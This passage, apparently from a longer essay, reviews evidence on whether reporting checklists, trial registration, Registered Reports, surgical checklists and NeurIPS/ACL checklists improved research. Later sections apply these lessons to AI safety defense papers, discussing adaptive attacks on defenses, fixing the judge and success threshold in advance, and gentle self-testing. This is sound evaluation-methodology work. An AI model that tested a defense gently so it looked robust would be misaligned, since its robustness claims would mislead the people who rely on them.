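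Other experiments asked peer reviewers to use reporting guidelines. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested two changes at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. The journal sent the usual reviewers of some papers a letter suggesting a reporting guideline, added a statistician to the reviewers of others, and did both for the rest of the papers that received a change. Assessors scored 115 papers before and after review on a scale from 36 to 180. The letter raised the score by 0.9 points (95% interval −0.3 to 2.1), and the statistician raised it by 5.5.

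*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a shorter, more pointed reminder would do better. It listed the ten most important and most poorly reported CONSORT items, selected using earlier research. Seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, emailed the list to reviewers of randomly chosen trials and asked them to request anything missing. Among the 243 trials the journals later published, papers adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so even the most favorable value is less than one extra item per paper. A parallel experiment on 178 published trial protocols (the plans researchers write before a trial) found a difference of half a percentage point.

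Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers are unpaid, busy and may not know the guidelines better than the authors do. Alternatively, the reviewers may have asked and the authors may not have responded properly. The published papers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Helping authors write their reports has produced mixed results. Blanco and colleagues cite one experiment in which an online writing aid based on CONSORT moderately improved reports. Hopewell and colleagues' WebCONSORT tool, which authors used when revising their papers, had no benefit. The most recent attempt responded to complaints that a checklist is awkward to use while writing. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) built guideline items into article templates and compared them with simply telling authors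 which guideline to use. They found no reliable evidence that the templates improved reporting. The team belongs to a center that promotes reporting guidelines, so it had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

### An expert with the checklist in hand

Two experiments had a specialist check each paper and tell its authors what was missing. In the first, again at *Medicina Clínica*, a senior statistician compared 92 papers with the relevant guideline and wrote a review of each. The journal was to send out these extra reviews for 51 of the papers, chosen at random. The reviews contained 13.5 suggestions on average and took a little over an hour each to prepare. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) reports that overall quality improved in 43% of papers with the extra review, compared with 20% of the others.

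The result on the main planned measure was less convincing. On a five-point quality scale, the extra review added 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.54, when the team had hoped for 0.40. Four papers in the comparison group had received the extra review by mistake. Counting them in the extra-review group raises the gain to 0.33 and puts the whole interval above zero, but it loses some of the protection against bias that randomization provides. Cobo and colleagues describe the effect as "not definitively demonstrated". Speich and colleagues later overstated it by citing it as a strong improvement. The experiment also provides little evidence about CONSORT in particular, because only five of the 92 papers were randomized trials and most of the rest were observational studies.

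In the most direct test of checking, Blanco and colleagues studied 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, all reports of randomized trials whose authors had already submitted a CONSORT form. For a random half, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well used the form to look up eight core items in each manuscript, then wrote a list of precise requests. One sample request was to specify who was blinded, not just state that the trial was double-blind. The editor sent the list to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

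Before review, the papers in the two groups adequately reported an average of 4.35 and 4.85 of the eight items, even though every author had filled in the form. After revision, the checked papers averaged 7.01 and the others 5.68. After adjustment for starting scores, the checked papers' advantage over the others was 1.43 items, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 2.58. Allocation concealment was among the items that improved most. Six of the nine checked papers that came back revised adequately reported all eight items. Only one paper in the other group did, and it had already done so before review.

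The journal rejected six of the 24 papers after review, three from each group, so there were no revised versions to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of these papers eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. Leaving the six out raises the gain to 1.75 items. The gain disappears if the three rejected papers in the checked group would not have improved at all and the three in the other group would have become perfect. That is very unlikely given how the other papers changed, but a result that depends on six papers needs repeating on a larger scale.

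Checking a trial report may not require a senior reviewer. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) found that trained junior researchers using a CONSORT-based tool identified inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual processes did. The study did not measure whether authors then corrected the problems.

### How firm is the contrast?

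The table groups the randomized experiments by who compared the paper with the checklist. The experiments used different scales, so effect sizes can't be compared across rows.

| Experiment | What the journal added | Who checked | Papers analyzed | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | A compulsory form for authors | Nobody | 672 | 1 of 38 points clearly improved |
| Cobo and colleagues (2007) | A letter suggesting a guideline | Peer reviewers, if they chose to | 115 | +0.9 on a scale of 36 to 180 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
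| Speich and colleagues, trials | An email listing ten items | Peer reviewers, if they chose to | 243 | +2.7 percentage points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | An email listing ten items | Peer reviewers, if they chose to | 178 | +0.5 percentage points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Cobo and colleagues (2011) | An extra review based on guidelines | A senior statistician | 92 | +0.25 on a five-point scale (−0.05 to 0.54) |
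| Blanco and colleagues | A check of the form and specific requests | A CONSORT specialist | 24 | +1.43 of 8 items (0.31 to 2.58) |

There is fairly good evidence that a request alone does little. It comes from four experiments on about 1,200 papers, run by three teams at several journals. The larger experiments were big enough to have detected a substantial gain, but small gains on particular items remain possible.

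The evidence that checking does more is much weaker. The two experiments cover 116 papers in total. Each relied on one checker at one journal, and Erik Cobo helped run both. In the 2011 experiment, the interval for the main result includes zero. Blanco and colleagues measured success on the same eight items that the student asked about, so their result shows that authors respond to specific requests but doesn't show that the rest of the paper improved.

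It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the checklist. In the 2007 experiment, adding a statistician improved papers whether or not the journal had suggested a guideline, and the 2011 experiment deliberately combined the two. An expert who reads the methods closely may matter most, with the checklist mainly keeping the reading systematic. A pooled analysis can hide this distinction. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) grouped the two *Medicina Clínica* experiments as tests of reviewers using a checklist and found no clear effect, although one had tested a letter that reviewers could ignore and the other a line-by-line check by a statistician.

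Evidence from outside the experiments mostly points the same way. Blanco and colleagues cite a dental journal where reporting improved remarkably after editors began checking for CONSORT items themselves. The results at ten Nature journals are harder to fit into this pattern. Those journals required authors to complete the journals' own reporting checklist, and the requirement appears to have worked, since Hair and colleagues report that reporting quality then improved significantly compared with similar journals.

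However, the Nature journals asked for their form at the first revision, when authors had passed the first round of review and had a strong reason to cooperate. Authors received the *PLOS ONE* form at submission, and a paper could advance without it. The Nature study was also not randomized, so the form's effect is hard to separate from anything else that changed at those journals. If timing and the prospect of publication explain the difference, a form could work without a line-by-line check as long as authors believe their answers affect acceptance, but none of the randomized experiments tested this.

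Checks at this stage come after the research is finished. In the 2011 experiment, authors followed the ordinary reviewers' suggestions more closely than the guideline-based ones. Cobo and colleagues suggest that authors who had not considered the guideline points when designing a study found it hard to address them afterwards. An editor can get researchers to report whether and how they concealed a trial's allocation, but if they didn't conceal it, it is too late to do so. By contrast, a team that never ran an adaptive attack on its defense can still run one before publication.

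## Did medical trials become more rigorous, or only better described?

The journal experiments measured what authors wrote, not how they ran their trials. To learn whether the trials themselves improved, researchers have mostly relied on the ratings that reviewers give each trial before pooling the results.

### What the ratings measure

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, asks its reviewers to judge each trial's risk of bias, which is how likely its methods are to distort its result. Reviewers rate the risk as low, high or unclear for each of several features, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence, whether they concealed the allocation and whom they blinded. A trial that used sealed, opaque, numbered envelopes would get "low" for allocation concealment. One that assigned patients by day of the week would get "high", because the enrolling doctor knows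 which treatment the next patient will receive. If the paper mentions only that assignment was random, the reviewers choose "unclear".

"Unclear" therefore marks a fault in the report, and "high" marks a fault in the trial. *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time* (Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues, 2017) used these ratings this way to track 20,920 trials from 2,001 Cochrane reviews. For allocation concealment, the share of unclear ratings fell from 70.1% of trials published in 1986–1990 to 44.6% of those from 2011–2014. The share of high ratings fell by far fewer percentage points, from 9.8% to 6.4%.

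Reviewers can rate a trial as having a high risk of bias only when the paper describes what the researchers did, so Dechartres and colleagues also calculated the share of high ratings among the clearly reported trials. That share fell from 32.7% to 11.6%, but better reporting alone can lower it. For example, 100 early trials might include 70 rated unclear, 10 high and 20 low. If 25 of the 70 concealed their allocation properly without saying so, and researchers running similar trials later report it, the count becomes 45 unclear, 10 high and 45 low. The share of high ratings among clearly reported trials then drops from 33% (10 of 30) to 18% (10 of 55) without any change in how the trials were run.

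The fall in the share of high ratings from 9.8% to 6.4% is harder to explain by better reporting alone. If researchers had only become more open, some of the newly described trials would have turned out to have poor methods, and the share of high ratings should have risen. The fall is therefore modest evidence that methods improved, but the unclear trials leave much room for doubt. Depending on how many of them had inadequate concealment, the true share could have been anywhere from 9.8% to 79.9% in the early period and from 6.4% to 51.0% in the later one.

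Other features changed by different amounts, and one got worse. The share of trials rated at high risk of bias for incomplete outcome data, a rating reviewers give when a trial loses or leaves out too many patients, fell from 19.8% to 14.5%. The share rated at high risk for the blinding of patients and staff rose from 31.0% to 36.1%.

In this study, unclear ratings seemed to fall more steeply in journals with a high impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles), which Dechartres and colleagues suggest have more resources for checking checklists. But the trend in inadequate methods showed no clear difference between journals with high and low impact factors. If the journals' requirements had improved the conduct of trials, methods should have improved more in the journals best able to enforce them. Impact factor is only a rough measure of a journal's ability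 to enforce its requirements, so this is weak evidence that the requirements didn't improve conduct.

The ratings are also imperfect. Dechartres and colleagues found 1,065 trials that more than one review had rated, and the ratings for allocation concealment agreed in 75% of them. Most disagreements were between low and unclear risk of bias, so ratings of high risk are probably more consistent. Some reviewers ask researchers for details that a paper leaves out. The researchers behind recent trials are presumably easier to reach, which would reduce the number of unclear ratings for those trials even if the papers described their methods no better.

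### Other samples

Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021), in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, used software to rate far more trials, published between 1966 and 2018. The software, RobotReviewer, learned from human ratings and estimates the probability that a trial is not at low risk of bias. These estimates fell overall, which Vinkers and colleagues interpret as a gradual improvement in methodological quality. However, the software combines high and unclear risk into one category, so the estimates could fall entirely because trials were better described. It also matched Cochrane's human ratings for allocation concealment only 70.7% of the time. Such errors matter less for a trend over many thousands of trials than for a verdict on one, unless they change as writing styles change.

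In *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues (2020) examined unclear ratings around the dates when CONSORT was published and revised. Of 6,471 rated items in 989 trials from 64 Cochrane reviews, 39% were unclear. The share was 44% for trials published up to 1995, 43% for 1996–2000, 41% for 2001–2009 and 35% from 2010. Only the last period differed significantly from the first. If the 1996 checklist had quickly changed how researchers wrote, the drop should have come sooner.

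The least encouraging results come from acupuncture. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 4,715 trials from 368 reviews and found no significant change over five decades in the share rated at high risk of bias for any of six features. Unclear ratings fell for two features, rose for three and did not change significantly for allocation concealment. Some high-risk ratings for blinding are unavoidable, because a practitioner inserting needles can hardly be kept from knowing whether the treatment is real. The test was also weak and could have missed a real but modest improvement, because half of the trials date from 2005 to 2012 and few come from the early years.

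The table compares the four studies on allocation concealment, the feature for which CONSORT's link with better reporting was strongest.

| Study | Trials | Periods compared | Rated unclear | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dechartres and colleagues | 20,920 | 1986–1990 and 2011–2014 | 70.1% to 44.6% | 9.8% to 6.4% |
| Rademaker and colleagues | 989 | Up to 1995 and from 2010 | 66% to 55% | Trend not reported |
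| Long and colleagues | 4,715 | Yearly, 1974–2017 | No significant trend | No significant trend |
| Vinkers and colleagues | 176,620 | 1990–1995 and 2010–2018 | 62.8% to 50.9%, combined with high | Not separated |

All four studies found a clearer improvement for the random sequence than for allocation concealment. This may be because the checklist item on the random sequence is easier to satisfy. An author can satisfy most reviewers by adding that a computer generated the sequence, while describing concealment takes more detail about who held the list and how the staff learned each assignment. Long and colleagues cite critics who argue that saying a computer generated the sequence does not identify a method and should be rated "unclear".

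*Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time* (To, Jones and colleagues, 2013) gives a clearer example of authors adopting an easy item without improving the rest. It covers 284 trial reports from ten prominent journals. In the five specialized journals, the share of reports with a CONSORT-style flow diagram of participants rose from 6.7% in 1995 to 83.7% in 2010. Over the same years, the share with a high score on a short scale covering randomization, blinding and dropouts went from 36.7% to 32.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the five general journals, the share with a high score rose from 21.9% to 76.5%. These scores also come from the reports, so they don't measure conduct directly, but the specialized journals show that authors can adopt the most visible part of a guideline and leave the rest of a report much as it was.

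### Why CONSORT can't take the credit

Other changes over the same decades could also have contributed to these trends. Between the early 1990s and the 2010s, according to Vinkers and colleagues, the average number of authors on a trial report rose from 5.2 to 7.8, and the average number of institutions from 3.2 to 4.8. Larger teams are more likely to include a statistician. Over the same period, medical journals began to require registration, funders became stricter and methods courses spread. None of the four trend studies has a comparison group of trials that CONSORT could not have influenced. Such a group would be hard to find, because even researchers publishing in journals that never endorsed the checklist could read it.

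The mix of trials changed too. Vinkers and colleagues suggest that blinding worsened because researchers ran more trials of non-drug treatments and more under everyday conditions, where blinding is often impractical. We would not blame CONSORT for worse blinding that arose this way, so we should not credit it with a decrease in some other fault without evidence that links the two.

According to the trend studies, trial reports became clearer on some points and methods probably improved somewhat, but nobody has shown how much of either change was due to reporting guidelines.

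### Choosing the outcome in advance

Researchers use the CONSORT checklist to report a trial after it is over. They register a trial before it begins, by entering it in a public database and naming its primary outcome, the main measurement they will use to judge the treatment.

The timing matters because a trial can measure many outcomes. Suppose researchers test a heart drug that does nothing and record 20 unrelated outcomes. At the usual statistical threshold, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can therefore report a success about 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% if they must choose it beforehand.

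If authors only have to state their primary outcome on a form, they can wait for the results, pick the most favorable outcome, and still fill in the form truthfully. Committing to an outcome beforehand removes that choice.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this effect in 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, and all the later ones were.

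Kaplan and Irvin also checked what the later trials could have reported if their researchers had been free to choose the outcome. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Adding those to the two successes would give at most 14 of 25, or 56%, almost exactly the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence for the proposed mechanism, although it shows only that the later researchers had other outcomes to choose from, not that the earlier ones had switched outcomes.

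Registration and the year 2000 coincide perfectly in this comparison, so any other change around that time could be responsible for the difference. Kaplan and Irvin considered several. The later trials did not use tougher comparison treatments, since 64% used a placebo compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry involvement was very common in the later trials and should have made success more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the NHLBI had begun to take a direct part in running most of its large trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot claim that registration caused the change.

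They don't examine another possible explanation, a change in the trials' primary outcomes, which can account for part of the fall in the success rate but probably not most of it. Many of the earlier trials had primary outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than the risk of a heart attack or death. By a rough count, 10 of the 17 early successes used such an outcome, compared with only 4 of the 25 later trials. Among trials that counted illness or death, the success rate still fell, from about 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterward.

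### Switching after registration

Trial registration rose substantially only when it became a condition of publication. Vinkers and colleagues note that experts had called for registration for two decades before a committee of leading medical editors imposed that condition, around 2004. Even so, only 46.7% of the trials published in 2010–2018 gave a registration number.

A registered outcome also constrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They took the planned outcomes from a protocol written before the trial began, or from the registry entry if no such protocol was available, and looked for each one in the published report. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change,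 so the team counted declared changes as correct.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without labeling them as new. Thirteen trials left out at least one planned primary outcome.

Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online.

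The replies show that endorsing CONSORT may commit a journal to little. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, but *The New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* both cited a lack of space, even though the reports included hundreds of unplanned outcomes.

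The editors' objections had some merit. The *Annals* editors replied that planned outcomes sometimes prove to be poor choices and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but CONSORT allows such changes as long as authors disclose them. The editors also complained that registry entries can be vague or out of date. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so the team had to rely on registry entries for the rest, and some mismatches may reflect careless registration rather than a switched outcome. *The New England Journal of Medicine*, where protocols were most often available, correctly presented 96% of primary outcomes.

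COMPare also didn't measure whether the switches made treatments look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies of such discrepancies. Only eight of those studies checked how switching affected statistical significance, and in those eight, switching favored significant results in half of the trials. So some switches are probably harmless, but a reader can't tell which without doing the comparison.

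Psychology and neuroscience have had similar trouble with preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies omitted a planned hypothesis and 57% added one. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis by Peter Clayson and colleagues of 92 preregistered studies of electrical brain activity that led to published papers. Only 15 fully followed their plans. Clayson attributes the lapses to hurried researchers who think small changes don't matter, not to fraud.

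Undeclared departures like these may help explain why comparisons of preregistered and ordinary psychology studies differ on whether preregistration lowers the share of positive results. A public plan lets readers catch such departures, but only if they check the paper against it.

### Acceptance before the results

A Registered Report goes further than registration because researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they collect data. Reviewers can ask for changes before the study begins, and the journal then agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, if the researchers follow the plan. This takes away the author's choice of what to report and the editor's choice of what to print. It also weakens the motive for switching, because a disappointing result no longer prevents publication.

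*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 published Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% figure is implausibly high. Psychologists usually consider a study well designed if it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been correct and every study had met that standard, about 80% would have found support. Unpublished failures, flexible analysis, or both presumably account for the difference.

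It is less certain how much of the gap comes from the format. Researchers chose whether to submit a Registered Report, and they may have chosen it for doubtful hypotheses, where guaranteed publication helps most. Many also used it to repeat earlier studies, whose findings may have been wrong. The gap stayed nearly as large when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, so replications cannot be the main reason. They call reduced bias a plausible factor but do not claim to have isolated it.

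A journal could also lower its share of positive results without raising its share of true ones, by accepting studies too small to detect anything. Reviewing the design first should guard against this, but there is still little evidence that it makes studies better. Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a comparison of Registered Reports with articles by the same lead authors and from the same journals. The researchers called the result preliminary because they had not run a randomized trial. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a survey of the research in psychology, still found the evidence limited.

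### A checklist for the operating room

All these requirements concern research. The surgical safety checklist is a test case for what happens when an authority requires a checklist for patient care itself. The operating team stops at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site, allergies, antibiotics and, at the end, the count of sponges and instruments.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues report introducing the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom surgical staff carried out all six of the safety steps tracked in the study rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

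The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could have contributed to the results. The staff also knew researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful regardless of the checklist. The hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local team to introduce the checklist and train the staff.

A much larger test came from Ontario, where nearly all hospitals adopted a surgical checklist around 2010, when the government began requiring them to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.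 The 95% interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the data are consistent with a worthwhile benefit but rule out anything like the halving seen in the eight hospitals.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation. Lucian Leape, a physician known for his work on medical errors, argued in an editorial published with the study that they probably had not used it that often. He wrote that ticking the boxes does nothing unless the team carries out the actions behind them, and that changing how a team works takes far longer than three months. On his account, the Ontario study tested the effect of requiring hospitals to report checklist use, and the checklist itself is still promising.

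That defense is reasonable, but supporters could use it to excuse any failure by saying that people who did not benefit were not really using the list. Urbach's data can't settle whether surgical teams really used it, because the data came from administrative records, which don't show what happened in the operating room. The result could also have other explanations. Ontario's death rate was already half what the eight hospitals' rate had been before they adopted the list, so Ontario had less to gain, and many of its surgical teams may already have been taking the same precautions.

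The dispute matters less than it may seem for anyone considering a mandate. A government can order hospitals to adopt a checklist and report that they use it. But the benefit may depend on training, local leadership and a willingness to stop and talk, which the order doesn't supply and which can be missing even when hospitals report nearly 100% compliance.

### From patients to attackers

The distinction between "unclear" and "high" is as useful for robustness tests in defense papers as it is for trials. A paper that doesn't explain how its attacks were built has a different fault from one that reports using a fixed set. A new disclosure rule should move papers from the first group to the second, so the number of visibly weak evaluations would rise at first, even if methods had not become worse.

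The medical practice of committing to a plan in advance partly carries over to AI safety. Before testing a defense, a team could commit to the model version, the harmful requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the threshold for counting an attack as successful. Otherwise, the team could make each of these choices after seeing which option gives the most flattering figure. Beyer and colleagues' experiment shows how much small details of the setup can change the result.

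The attack itself is much harder to specify in advance. Someone who attacks a defense adaptively tries something, studies why it failed and changes course, so a complete plan written beforehand would amount to a static test. The team could commit to a minimum number of hours or a computing budget, but hours spent by people who hope the attack fails are worth little. A Registered Report's promise of publication would help more, because a team whose paper will appear whether or not its defense survives has less reason to test it gently.

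Careless work also affects drug trials and defense tests differently. In an ordinary drug trial, missed doses and sloppy measurements tend to hide a benefit, so people who hope for success have some reason to be careful. A defense succeeds in a test when the attack fails, and careless attacks fail more often. The closer medical comparison is a company's search for side effects of its own drug, since a less thorough search will find fewer.

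Above all, trials estimate an average effect. If a drug helps 30% of the patients in a well-run trial, it should help roughly 30% of similar patients next year, because heart disease does not change in response to a published paper. (Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic are a partial exception.) Random assignment makes this estimate trustworthy even when researchers don't know every way in which patients differ. Robustness testing has no equivalent of random assignment. A defense that stops 99% of a thousand attacks may stop none of next year's, because attackers can read the paper, look for the 1% that succeed, and use only those.

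Defense research does have one advantage over medicine, because its claims are easier to test. Repeating a drug trial would take years and hundreds of patients, so a reader who doubts one usually has to depend on the report. A skeptic who has the code for a defense and access to the model can attack the defense directly, and a complete report can provide what they need to do it.

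## What have author checklists changed in machine learning papers?

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began to require a checklist with every submission. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), who introduced the checklist, cite Edward Raff's attempt to replicate the results of 255 machine learning papers. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them overall, but the rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. This suggests that the papers left out details only their authors knew, and that fuller papers might be easier to replicate. However, authors who were sure of their results may also have been more willing to help.

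### The NeurIPS program of 2019

The checklist was one part of a larger program. Authors filled it in when they submitted a paper and again when they handed in the final version. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as whether the paper clearly defined its error bars, which show how far a result might vary by chance. Under a separate policy, the conference expected but did not require authors to publish their code if an accepted paper presented experiments with a new algorithm. In a reproducibility challenge, volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to redo the experiments in 173 accepted papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports. Pineau and colleagues give no success rate because they found that most such reports could not be reduced to a score.

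The clearest change was in code sharing: fewer than half of NeurIPS papers came with code in their final version in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. The checklist probably contributed little to this increase, because NeurIPS had already tried an earlier version of it on the final versions of the 2018 papers. ICML, which adopted the checklist only in 2020, reached 67% in 2019 after telling authors that it "highly" encouraged them to submit code and would take it into account. The conferences' code policies, or a general trend toward sharing code, fit these figures better.

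Other results were less encouraging. When the conference asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper, 34% said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores. Pineau and colleagues count this in the checklist's favor, but reviewers who like a paper may also rate its checklist answers more generously. Authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so most of the papers in that 36% presumably contained experiments whose results could have varied by chance. "Not applicable" would be wrong for a paper that tests a defense, because attack success rates also vary by chance.

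Pineau and colleagues write that they have no "concluding evidence" that the program affected the quality of the work. Every author had to fill in the form, so there was no comparison group. The questions they leave open include how accurate the answers are and whether the checklist makes the final papers sounder.

### Declared code and confirmed code

The program did allow a rough check on one answer, because authors and reviewers both recorded whether a submission came with code. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) put the share of submissions whose authors declared code at 38.8%. At least one reviewer confirmed the code for 71.5% of those submissions, so the share with confirmed code was

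$$0.388 \times 0.715 \approx 0.277$$

or 27.7%. Out of every 1,000 submissions, authors declared code for 388, and reviewers confirmed it for 277 and failed to confirm it for the other 111.

Some of the 111 declarations that Magnusson and colleagues treat as false were probably true. A reviewer can easily overlook a file or a link, and some authors may have meant that they would publish the code later, as comments on similar forms at other conferences suggest.

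The confirmed figure could also be too high, because one reviewer's report was enough to count code as confirmed. NeurIPS reviewers noted that a paper had code 5,298 times, but looked at the code only 2,255 times and found it useful 1,315 times. Some of the confirmed code might therefore have been incomplete or failed to run.

Code availability is about the easiest item on the checklist to verify. If more than a quarter of the declarations about code went unconfirmed, reviewers would find it much harder to confirm that a team had properly adapted an attack to its own defense.

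*Position* (2026) examined papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with code was stagnating or declining, at around 50%. Its method differs from the one used in 2019, so the share has not necessarily fallen from 74.4%. Some links led to repositories that contained only a brief readme file. Many papers supplied the code for training a model but not the trained model. If a defense depends on training, a skeptic would then have to rebuild the model before attacking it, and could not be sure that the rebuilt version matched the one in the paper.

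### Ten thousand forms from language research

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), which deals with software for human language, introduced a similar form in 2020. Authors had to declare whether their paper included details such as the computing equipment used or the number of parameters in each model, but they did not have to include those details. Magnusson and colleagues analyzed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

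Authors reported eight of the ten items that could be compared more often in the accepted papers than in 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading NLP conference. Other researchers had checked those 50 papers by hand before the form existed.

This is weak evidence, as Magnusson and colleagues largely accept. The later figures come from authors' reports on their own papers, while the earlier ones come from outsiders who read the papers. If authors overstated other items as much as they may have overstated code at NeurIPS, an item that 80% of them declared would be present in 57% of papers. The baseline is also only 50 papers, so if 25 of them included an item, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 36% to 64%. One bias would make any increase look smaller, because the early sample contained only papers with experimental results, which are more likely to include such details. Two of the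 three researchers, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge, had also helped create the checklist.

The first rise, whatever its size, did not continue. Excluding items whose wording had changed and forms that authors could leave blank, the share of each answer to an item differed by at most 6.6 percentage points across the four conferences, and the largest differences averaged 2.2 points. Magnusson and colleagues conclude that reporting had stagnated. The conferences fell within about a year, a short time for habits to change, but a longer study of another field also found slow progress. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) graded 168 papers from one track of a conference between 2016 and 2025. Reporting became gradually more complete, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and only 36.9% of the papers came with any material beyond the manuscript. Because that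 study used a checklist to grade papers rather than to question authors, it shows how slowly reporting can change but doesn't test the effect of requiring authors to complete a checklist.

Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. Careful researchers probably write better papers and also report more, so this doesn't show that ticking "yes" or reporting more gets a paper accepted. At NeurIPS 2019, for all but one of the items on experimental results, papers marked "yes" had a below-average acceptance rate, possibly because theoretical papers, to which those items don't apply, did well.

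The trend did not hold for authors who answered "yes" to everything. Their 664 submissions had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these forms were inaccurate, because the form was compulsory at submission and choosing the same answer throughout is the quickest way to complete it. At the one conference that let authors leave items blank, the 89 submissions with completely blank forms had an acceptance rate 24.1 points below average, so weak papers seem more likely to come with careless forms.

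Part of the drop may have a different cause. An author who truthfully answers "yes" to every item must have collected new data, because one item is about describing how that data was collected. In the same set of submissions, papers with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 points lower than the rest. Some of the all-"yes" checklists may therefore have been truthful and come from a kind of paper that reviewers accept less often.

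If Magnusson and colleagues are right about the rest, the low acceptance rate is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that reviewers judged the papers rather than the completed checklists. It would also mean that reviewers gained little from the checklists. Still, when two conferences asked reviewers about the checklist, 17.0% called it very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful.

### Published forms and checked declarations

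Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the forms to make authors more accountable. EMNLP did so in 2025 for every accepted paper, and authors knew beforehand that it would. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined those 3,214 forms. By then the checklist had 23 questions, covering ethics and social impact as well as experiments. Authors who answered "yes" to a detailed question had to cite a section of the paper, and those who answered "no" generally had to explain why.

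Many forms contained contradictory answers. For example, an author might say that a paper neither used nor created any data or software, and then say that it documented them. At least one such contradiction appeared in 15.5% of main-conference forms and 18.1% of forms for Findings, a companion publication for papers that miss the main program. (Jinnath and Zhao's abstract gives 6%, but their count of 281 out of 1,809 main-conference papers comes to 15.5%.) Software could prevent these errors by switching off questions that no longer apply, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

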